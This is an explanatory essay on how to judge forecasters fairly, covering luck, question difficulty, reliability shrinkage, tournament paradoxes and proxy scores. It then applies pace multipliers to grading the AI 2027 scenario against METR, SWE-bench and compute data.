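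Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers. Many of them use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student at the same time. For questions with right and wrong answers, a common version is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. If a is 1, an average person (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of getting an average question (b = 0) right and a 12% chance on a hard one (b = 2). A very able person (θ = 2) has an 88% chance on the average question and a 50% chance on the hard one.

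Bo and colleagues adapted this to forecasting. They round each forecast to one of six probabilities, and the model predicts how likely a forecaster is to get each possible Brier score on each question. A forecaster's estimated ability is a weighted sum of her Brier scores, with more weight on questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

The method depends on people answering the same questions. Suppose one analyst forecasts only car companies' profits and another forecasts only telecoms companies' profits. If the first scores better, she may be the better forecaster, or car companies may be more predictable. If many other analysts forecast both industries, their results show which one is harder. The model also assumes that both industries require the same kind of expertise.

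Bo and colleagues had unusually good data for this, from 241 forecasters who had each answered at least 127 of the 157 questions. The model's estimates explained 39% of the variation in how well 130 of these forecasters did the following year, while the forecasters' past Brier scores explained 37%. The gain was small for a complicated model, probably in part because the forecasters had answered nearly the same questions, which left little difference in difficulty to correct.

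The model also fitted the forecasts poorly more often for questions that ended in a change (13 of 32) than for those that ended in the status quo (7 of 120). Many yearly lists about AI consist almost entirely of predicted changes.

Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters whose true ability they knew, then deleted some of the answers to see how much overlap the model needs. With every answer present, the correlation between estimated and true ability was 0.97. With 80% of the answers missing, it was still 0.88, or 0.85 if the weaker forecasters had skipped more questions. But even then, each question had an average of 60 answers.

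A yearly list from one forecaster has only one answer per question, so with ten predictions the model would have to estimate ten difficulties and one ability from ten results, which is impossible. The forecaster could fix this by asking the same few dozen people to give probabilities for the predictions on every new list the day it comes out. The State of AI Report already invites readers to vote on its nine open predictions for 2027. If enough of the same readers vote every year, and the report keeps early votes separate from late ones, anyone could compare a bad year for the authors with how the readers did.

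## How much skill a short record can show

After we allow for the grader, luck and question difficulty, the rest of a forecaster's advantage may be skill. Skill is the part that matters when deciding whom to believe next time, but a short record shows very little of it.

### Forecasting skill lasts

Some scholars have argued that an accurate forecast about world politics is just a lucky match between what someone already believed and what happened. If so, a good score one year would not help predict the next year's score. The Good Judgment Project tested this on a large scale.

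From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five teams. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran, recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

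Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. They found that forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". AI Impacts gives the correlation between people's performance in one year and the next as 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

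Each year the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have.

Some of that persistence may have come from the teams. Top performers usually fall back toward the average because some of them were lucky, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters didn't, two years in a row. They also had better working conditions after their promotion to elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. AI Impacts suspects that the figures understate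 skill, because unpaid volunteers have children, change jobs and stop reading the news for a month.

Other comparisons from the same project show less persistence. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded on outcomes and were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. The leaderboard gave forecasters the median score for any question they skipped, which pulled less active people toward the middle and may explain part of the difference from 0.65.

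### Past accuracy and test scores

Researchers have also tried to identify good forecasters from tests of reasoning and knowledge. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017, allows a direct comparison, because its forecasters took such tests before they started. The first season had 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts each, and the second had 547 people who were paid to take part. Atanasov and Himmelstein list how strongly several measures correlated with accuracy:

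| Measure | Volunteers | Paid forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a separate set of questions | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Completing number series | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Numeracy | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Education | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor in both seasons. A test with a correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy, while a correlation of 0.54 corresponds to about 29%.

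The tests were most useful at the start, when nobody had a record. Once 20 questions had resolved, people's records predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. For the volunteers, though, the record has to include how active they were, because until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than how accurate those forecasts had been.

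### How many questions it takes

Suppose Anna's expected Brier score is 0.02 better than Ben's. They answer the same questions, but she won't beat him by 0.02 every time. The gap between their scores varies from question to question, and we'll suppose that it has a standard deviation of 0.15. The number of shared questions we need is:

questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation / expected gap)²

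The 2.8 gives us an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anna and Ben would need (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)², or about 440 questions. If Anna's advantage were 0.04, they would need about 110, because doubling the gap cuts the number of questions to a quarter.

With only ten shared questions, Anna's expected advantage would have to be about 0.13 for us to have the same chance of detecting it. That is more than half the difference between the scores of a perfect forecaster and one who always says 50%.

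The standard deviation depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. MacKay shows that it can't exceed the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their probabilities, and that it comes close to this limit when the events have roughly even odds. So 0.15 is about right for forecasters who typically differ by 15 percentage points. His rule that a winner needs a lead of 0.02 follows from the same result. If two forecasters typically differ by ten points over 100 questions, the gap in their average scores due to luck has a standard deviation of up to 0.10/√100, or 0.01, and a lead of 0.02 is two standard deviations at that limit. Over ten questions, the required lead would be about 0.06.

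Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. A perfect forecaster knows the true chance of every event, and worse forecasters give that chance plus random errors of various sizes. All are scored with the log score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, and the contest is repeated a thousand times. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in ability, the perfect forecaster's advantage was statistically significant less than half the time.

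Just coming out ahead is easier. Over 50 questions, the perfect forecaster beat the worst of the others 92% of the time. She won 76% of the time against someone with half as much random error, whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. But one forecaster will usually come out ahead even if both are equally good, so a win by itself is fairly weak evidence.

One reader of the simulation asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't detect is worth worrying about. The author replied that a consistent ten-point error does matter, and that even an error that large is hard to detect. Both have a point. Someone who wants advice on a single event can safely ignore a small gap between two forecasters, but it adds up for an organisation that relies on hundreds of forecasts a year.

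These figures may be compatible with the common rule of thumb that about 100 questions are enough to identify good forecasters, because Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend roughly that number for a different task. They suggest starting with thousands of people and keeping the top 2%, who differ from the average by much more than 0.02. In the Good Judgment Project's second year, the best forecaster scored 0.14 on Brier's original scale and a middling score was about 0.32, which is a gap of 0.09 on the modern scale. About 90 questions would be enough to detect a gap that large, even if the standard deviation for such different forecasters were 0.30. The real gap is probably smaller, though, because the best score of the year probably includes some luck.

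A hundred questions can therefore be enough to tell excellent forecasters from average ones, but not to tell good forecasters apart. With fewer questions, even excellent and average forecasters are hard to distinguish. The online guide *Brier Score* estimates that someone who averages 0.21 could score 0.16 in a 30-question contest through luck alone. In the guide's table for questions lasting one to 12 months, enthusiastic amateurs typically score 0.23 and the best forecasters 0.15, so luck in one contest can change a score by more than half the difference between the two groups.

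### Why the winner may not be one of the best

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) shows that the winner of a large tournament can't always be expected to be one of the best forecasters, even if better forecasters usually beat worse ones.

His simulated tournament has 100 questions. The true chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, with ten questions at each level. A contestant with a ten-point error gives a probability ten points too high or too low, at random, on every question. In one-to-one contests, someone with a ten-point error beats someone with a 15-point error 78% of the time, and someone with a 20-point error 92% of the time.

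Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score and in effect have one entry between them. Contestants with errors of around ten points do worse on average, but each makes different errors. There are so many of them that a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions, and those few will score better than someone who knew the true probabilities.

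Aldous works through an example in which all 100 events have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, so her squared errors always add up to exactly 25. As in MacKay's comparison, a rival who says 40% or 60% at random still has about a 15% chance of beating her. Out of 100 such rivals, about 15 should beat her, and the chance that none will is less than one in a million. With 300 contestants whose errors range up to 30 points, Aldous expects a winning score of around 23, which the perfect forecaster can never reach.

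The paradox is strongest when the field includes almost perfect forecasters. When Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate by up to 15 points, the better forecasters became more likely to win or finish in the top ten, but they still did so less often than one might guess.

His model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which he considers unrealistic. Real contestants read the same news, so on any question most of them will probably be wrong in the same direction. That gives someone in the middle of the field less chance of winning by luck. We can conclude that winning is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, but not that the 100th-best forecaster usually wins real tournaments.

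Aldous also applies this to the superforecasters. If finishing near the top is partly luck, choosing the top 2% is a less reliable way to find talent than it seems, and training and teamwork may explain more of the superforecasters' later success. This is a reasonable explanation for why 70% kept their status, but a weaker one for the correlation of 0.65, which covers all the forecasters, not only those who joined elite teams.

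Real tournaments can also reward gambling. MacKay points out that a contestant who is second or third near the end, and who believes a team has a 55% chance of winning, might say 100% to try to overtake the leader. When he was leading his own department's tournament, he switched to more cautious probabilities, almost the same as the bookmakers' odds. He estimated that the 64 matches were enough to rank the top 15 to 20 players only to within three to five places.

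### People who called the big one

Forecasters often become famous for a single correct prediction, such as a stock market crash or a product that nobody else expected to succeed. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success may be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions.

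Suppose ten out of 1,000 new companies will become huge successes. Eight of those ten show a promising early sign, but so do 99 of the other 990. A company with the sign therefore has only about a 7% chance of becoming a huge success (8 out of 107).

A careful forecaster never predicts that any particular company will be a huge success, because the odds are always against it. She misses all ten huge successes, so she is wrong ten times in 1,000. A forecaster who overreacts predicts success whenever he sees the sign. He correctly names eight of the ten, but he is wrong 101 times. Anyone who looks only at correct predictions of huge success will notice only the forecaster who overreacts.

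In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang derive the general result from a formal model of forecasting. They also report that two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal are consistent with it.

The argument doesn't discredit everyone who correctly predicts something extreme, because a person with better information would also make such predictions, and would make fewer false ones. To judge whether a forecaster has better information, we need all her predictions, including the successes and crashes that never happened. Probabilities help too. A forecaster who gave each promising company a 7% chance would have expressed everything she could learn from the early sign without pretending to know more.

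### Shrinking a score toward the average

All this suggests that we should discount an unusually good or bad score, and there is a standard formula for how much:

estimated ability = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

If a score is the sum of lasting skill and luck, the correlation between two records of the same length estimates their reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. The Good Judgment Project asked about 100 questions a year, so its year-to-year correlation of 0.65 suggests that a record of 100 questions has a reliability of about 0.65.

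Shorter records are less reliable because luck has less time to average out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a test's reliability changes with its length, can be written as:

reliability of n questions = n / (n + k)

Here k is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between scores. If 100 questions have a reliability of 0.65, k is about 54. Ten questions then have a reliability of 10/(10 + 54), or about 0.16.

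Suppose the average forecaster gets 50% of a list right, and Anna gets seven out of ten. Her score is 20 points above average, but our estimate of her ability is only 50 + 0.16 × 20, or about 53%. If most forecasters are close to average, most of the people who get seven out of ten will be fairly ordinary forecasters who had a good year.

The estimate is still uncertain. If these are yes-or-no predictions with roughly even odds, a reliability of 0.16 implies that about two-thirds of forecasters have true hit rates between 43% and 57%. Anna's true rate could then plausibly be between about 41% and 65%.

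The same calculation helps with the forecaster in the opening puzzle, who went from five hits to two. If two people had earned those scores on the same list, we would estimate that their abilities differed by about five percentage points, not 30. But one person earned both scores, and we have no strong evidence that her ability changed, so it makes more sense to combine the two lists. She then has seven hits out of 20, with a reliability of about 0.27 for 20 questions. If the group average were 45%, our best estimate of her hit rate would be about 42%.

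### How far to trust the 0.16

The formula is simple, but the reliability that goes into it is hard to pin down. Different comparisons imply very different values for ten questions:

| Comparison | Questions per record | Correlation | Implied reliability of ten questions | Points supported by a score 20 points above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons | About 100 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 1 |
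| Good Judgment Project, one year to the next | About 100 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, paid forecasters | About 27 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of each person's questions | About 21 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 12 |

For the last row, researchers randomly split the questions of 515 forecasters into halves, as Atanasov and Himmelstein describe. The two halves tend to contain related questions, so a person who understood one conflict well could do well in both. They also cover the same period, so changes in a forecaster's effort or circumstances affect both alike. Comparisons between years are more relevant to predicting how a forecaster will do next year.

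All four rows also come from people who gave probabilities, many of whom updated their forecasts as news came in. A yearly list of yes-or-no predictions contains less information. Aldous calls counting correct answers "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters. I would therefore treat 0.16 as a reasonable starting point for a ten-item scorecard, not a measured value.

Another way to choose a number is to estimate how much true hit rates vary in the group. If their standard deviation is seven percentage points, ten predictions with roughly even odds have a reliability of about 0.16. If it is 15 points, the reliability is about 0.5, and Anna's seven out of ten would support an estimate of 60%.

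So the choice of group matters. Scores from a group of very similar forecasters have low reliability, even if all of them are excellent, because their skill differs so little. Similarly, Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that IQ would probably correlate only weakly with accuracy in a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140. The group also has to include people we would never have noticed. If we compare a famous forecaster only with others who became famous after a good year, the average will be too high.

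The formula makes other assumptions, and a yearly list can break any of them:

- **Skill stays the same.** If a forecaster has changed her methods or moved to a new field, her old results deserve less weight.
- **The questions are equally hard.** If they aren't, we should adjust for difficulty first, for example with a comparator or an item response model.
- **The outcomes are independent.** If they aren't, n should be the effective number of forecasts, which may be far below ten.
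- **Abilities follow a bell curve.** If a field contains a few brilliant people and a crowd of average ones, the formula will pull the brilliant ones too far toward the middle.

We may also know something about a forecaster besides her score. If Anna has already spent two years among the superforecasters, we should shrink her latest score toward their average rather than everyone's.

### Learning more from few outcomes

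The easiest improvement is for forecasters to answer the same questions. When Anna and Ben forecast the same event, a surprise tends to hurt both their scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of its effect, which wouldn't happen if they answered separate lists. With the mix of questions in Aldous's simulation, luck would make even two perfect forecasters' scores on separate lists differ so much that detecting a gap of 0.02 would take more than 1,300 questions each, compared with about 440 shared ones. Metaculus suggests that forecasting platforms share their questions so that everyone's records become comparable over time. People who publish yearly lists could do the same, but they would have to give up some freedom to choose their own subjects.

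**Proxy scoring** can score forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster's proxy score is the squared difference between their probability and the crowd's, which stands in for the truth. If the crowd says 70%, Anna says 80% and Ben says 50%, Anna's proxy score is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.04.

The *Brier Score* guide describes a similar method, which calculates the Brier score for both possible outcomes and weights each by the crowd's probability of that outcome. Anna's expected score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64, or 0.22, and Ben's is 0.25. The gap is 0.03 by either method. The two methods always give the same gap because the expected score is the proxy score plus c(1 − c), where c is the crowd's probability, and c(1 − c) is the same for every forecaster.

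Proxy scores predict accuracy fairly well. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when researchers compared pairs of forecasters on 30 questions, the one with the better proxy score went on to be more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. In their own analysis of the Good Judgment Project, proxy scores on half of a person's questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.74 for actual accuracy. The correlation was still 0.52 when they used only each person's first forecast on a question, which is available almost immediately.

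The main weakness of proxy scores is that anyone can get a perfect one by copying the crowd. A forecaster who knows something the crowd doesn't will look bad until the questions resolve. If the crowd says 30% and Anna correctly says 80%, her proxy score is a poor 0.25. In a smaller study of 175 people and 11 questions, proxy scores were slightly better at distinguishing among poor forecasters than among strong ones, so they are useful for narrowing a large field.

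Proficiency tests avoid the need for a long record. Single tests of reasoning usually have correlations of only 0.15 to 0.30 with accuracy, but some have higher ones. One of these asks for probabilities and checks whether they are consistent with one another. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, its 18-item version had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, and a nine-item version 0.39. The comparison with other tests is rough, because that study measured accuracy on only 11 questions, and these correlations tend to rise when researchers use more.

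Combining several tests helps further. The Forecasting Research Institute's Forecasting Proficiency Test includes tasks such as extending patterns and updating a probability after new information. These tasks alone account for roughly 40% of the variation in how well people forecast in other settings. Adding real forecasting questions raises that to more than 60%, but the results then take a month or more. The test is better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best, so it would be more useful for screening applicants than for deciding which of two well-known forecasters to believe.

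## Grading forecasts of how fast AI will improve

The predictions so far have been about events, which either happen or don't. Many AI forecasts instead describe a path, such as how capable AI systems will be in each month of the next few years. Reality almost never follows such a path exactly, so almost all of these forecasts would be graded as misses, which wouldn't tell us much. It's more useful to compare how fast AI is improving with how fast the forecast said it would.

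### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast described. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as forecast.

Suppose AI systems can complete one-hour tasks today, and Anna predicts they will complete eight-hour tasks in a year, with the length doubling every four months. A year later they can complete only four-hour tasks. Anna expected them to reach that level after eight months, but they took twelve, so the multiplier is 8/12, or 0.67.

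A grader who used a different unit would get a different answer:

| Measure | Anna's forecast | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Hours gained | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Final task length | 8 hours | 4 hours | 0.50 |

Counting doublings gives the right pace here because Anna predicted steady doubling. Counting hours makes progress look slower, since more than half of the hours she expected AI systems to gain come from the last doubling. The final length doesn't measure pace, because AI systems would have scored 0.13 even if they hadn't improved.

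### The first grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarised the plot in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by early 2028.

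In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

That figure combines some very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But its valuation was well behind. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June 2025, two months later. OpenAI was at that level in October, after six months, which gives a multiplier of about 0.33. (A private company's valuation usually changes only when investors agree on a new price, so the exact date is partly an accident.)

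The overall figure also depends on how we average the results:

| Method | Pace compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |

The gap arises because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If all seven had a multiplier of exactly 1, the other eight would have to average 0.53 to produce a mean of 0.75. If computing power were instead one of five equal categories, and the other four averaged 0.53, the overall figure would fall to about 0.62. Progress would be the same, but the weight on computing power would drop from 47% to 20%.

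Lifland and Kokotajlo have a good reason for preferring categories. They consider computing power less central than other areas, because they are mostly unsure how capable AI will be with a given amount of it, and they can track capability directly. The seven predictions also probably tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less evidence than seven independent ones. Some of the data is poor too. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they have "extremely wide uncertainty" about it.

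Category averages have the opposite weakness, because a category that contains one doubtful estimate counts as much as a category with seven predictions. They make sense for judging how soon advanced AI will arrive, but they are harder to justify for judging how well the authors forecast, because they give so little weight to a subject on which the authors chose to make nearly half of their predictions. Fixing the weights before seeing any results would avoid the argument. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo published both figures and preferred the one that made their scenario look less accurate.

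Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptions, which had no numbers, to be on pace. Some of these were almost certain to hold, such as a company training its AI to follow a written set of rules. They admit this was already true when they published the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how fast AI is improving. A multiplier on pace also can't capture some errors, such as how far apart the companies are. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimate a lead of zero to two months.

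### A wrong curve and a wrong starting point

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures the coding time horizon of AI models, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is how long it would take a human programmer. For AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

They found it was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher figure comes from a typical run of their April 2025 forecasting model in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The lower one comes from the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The same data therefore shows growth either slightly faster than predicted or about a third slower, depending on which curve we use.

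Readers checking whether the published forecast was accurate should use the published curve, because that is what people saw at the time. The corrected curve is better evidence about the model behind it, which matters for predicting what comes next. But a forecaster who can replace a curve after seeing the data can easily improve their score, so the scorecard should include the scores for both curves.

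AI's effect on the speed of AI research had a multiplier of only 0.17. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had compared their latest estimate of the speed-up with their original estimate for April 2025, which they now thought was too high.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 30% faster and predicts 50% a year later.

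| | Original starting point | Revised starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up at the start | 30% | 13% |
| Latest estimate | 33% | 33% |
| Actual gain | 3 points | 20 points |
| Predicted gain | 20 points | 20 points |
| Pace multiplier | 0.15 | 1.00 |

In this example, the forecasters predicted the speed of progress correctly but overestimated the starting level. AI is therefore still behind their schedule, but a multiplier of 0.15 would make it look as though it was barely improving.

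Estimates of the speed-up are also very uncertain. METR tried to measure it with randomised trials comparing programmers' work with and without AI. Its first trial found that tasks took longer with AI, and a later one found that programmers were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this method unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a much larger effect, with their coding speed-up rising from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. But the first figure is a median from a group of heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the increase could come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

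### Did AI speed up, or did the grading change?

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the first verdict, that progress had been "roughly two-thirds" of the expected pace, but left out the alternative averages. In July 2026 the authors revised the figure to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

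AI progress may have accelerated over those six months, but the list of predictions also changed. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. It left out a prediction about the computing power of China's leading AI company for lack of data. It also replaced the single estimate of research speed-up with two, one for publicly available AI and one for the companies' internal systems.

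At least one of the dropped predictions had gone badly. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, a multiplier of 0.19 if we count in points. If five equal categories have an average multiplier of 0.65 and one of them is at 0.19, removing that one raises the average to about 0.77, even though AI progress hasn't changed. The real effect may have been smaller, because dropping the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, could have lowered the average.

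Dropping old predictions is reasonable when the aim is to describe current progress. But it means the February and August figures come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure acceleration.

There is separate evidence that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends to four measures of capability and checked how well each trend predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. However, Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, and OpenAI released its first one in December 2024, before AI 2027 came out. Much of the acceleration was therefore probably already under way by then, and it can't by itself explain why the verdict improved between February and August 2026.

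A reader can separate the two causes by averaging only the predictions that appear in both gradings, using the same weights each time. Any change in that average must come from new events or revised data. The rest of the rise comes from the choice of predictions and weights. The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet with each grading, so anyone can try this.

The August grading also shows why the measure should stay fixed. The authors' biggest error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, but they think AI is much more prominent than a year earlier and wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but the poor result has to stay on the scorecard, because forecasters rarely look for a better measure after a good result.

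Two versions of the August post differ slightly, which raises a similar problem. The scenario predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind the leading American ones. The version on the authors' blog cites an actual gap of about seven months, while another version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), cites about four. Both call the prediction "basically right". A stated margin of error would let readers check whether both gaps are close enough to six months for that grade.

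The newest assessment, METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic, is much more dramatic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the AI 2027 team as saying that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of their scenario.

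About 19 months had passed since publication, so being five months ahead implies a multiplier of about 24/19, or 1.26. In February, the multiplier for research speed-up was 0.17. AI's contribution to research may well have grown quickly over those months, but the evidence also changed, because METR had access to data from inside the company, including unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

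The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Even if METR is right, its result covers only one company and one part of the scenario, so it doesn't replace the 70–90% figure for the whole scenario.

### What a multiplier implies for the dates

If reality keeps moving at the same fraction of the predicted pace, we can turn the multiplier into a date:

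implied date = start date + (predicted date − start date) / pace multiplier

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding completely around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Those dates are 1.75 and 2.75 years after the scenario was published in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the first milestone takes 1.75/0.65, or about 2.7 years, and arrives in December 2027.

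| Pace multiplier | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The difference between 65% and 75% moves the first date by about four months and the second by about seven. Switching from category averages to an average of individual predictions alone would therefore have brought the implied arrival of superintelligence forward by half a year.

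Lifland and Kokotajlo think these dates are probably too early. They expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so progress that is now at 65% of the scenario's pace should fall further behind it. When they adjusted for this using their own forecasting model, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. The adjustment depends on the model, which leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware development. Including that would make the adjusted dates earlier.

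The scenario's date also doesn't match every author's own forecast. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than full coding automation, was 2030. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would still be faster than he expected. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the 75% pace very little weight and moved his forecast forward by only one month because of it.

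### When the measuring instrument changes

All these calculations assume that the measurements mean the same thing every year, but AI benchmarks change often. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed some flawed ones. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, METR's estimates of the rate of AI progress then rose a lot. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

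If a correction like that cut the four-hour result in Anna's example by 20%, the new figure would be 3.2 hours, or 1.68 doublings from one hour. The multiplier would fall from 0.67 to 0.56, even though AI systems would be no less capable than before.

A bigger problem is that the test can no longer measure the strongest models precisely. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and others that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite. We can be fairly confident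 that such a model is better than its predecessors, but we don't know by how much.

In November 2026, METR published results from an updated suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they again depend on human graders, whose standards can drift.

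SWE-bench Verified has a different fault. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that some of its tests reject correct solutions. If this happened on a tenth of the problems, an AI that solved every problem correctly would score only about 90%, and the 85% that AI 2027 predicted would be close to the maximum. A pace multiplier based on the score would then understate progress near the top. The faulty tests probably don't explain the whole miss, though, because there was still room for improvement when the best score was 74.5%, and it rose to 81% by the end of 2025.

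Even a benchmark without errors may not measure what we care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares benchmark results with how AI performs on real work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that AI 2027's time horizons are more than 100 times too long for this kind of work.

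That doesn't by itself change the pace multiplier. If real tasks were always 100 times harder than METR's, time horizons on real work would be 100 times shorter but would double just as often. Naam also reports a finding that matters more for the pace, which is that time horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and AI 2027 stated its forecast on METR's scale, so it would be unfair to grade it on OpenAI's. But if the gap keeps growing, a good grade on METR's scale will be less and less useful for predicting when AI can do research on its own.

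### Freezing the source

The best protection is to fix the measuring instrument when the forecast is published and keep a record of every later change:

1. Publish the starting value, the unit, the weight of each prediction and the exact version of the benchmark along with the forecast. Save a copy of the data and of the numbers behind any graph.
2. On the grading date, calculate the multiplier using that version and those weights.
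3. Calculate it again using the latest corrections, and publish both results.
4. Log every revision, with its date, the old and new values, the reason and the effect on the multiplier.
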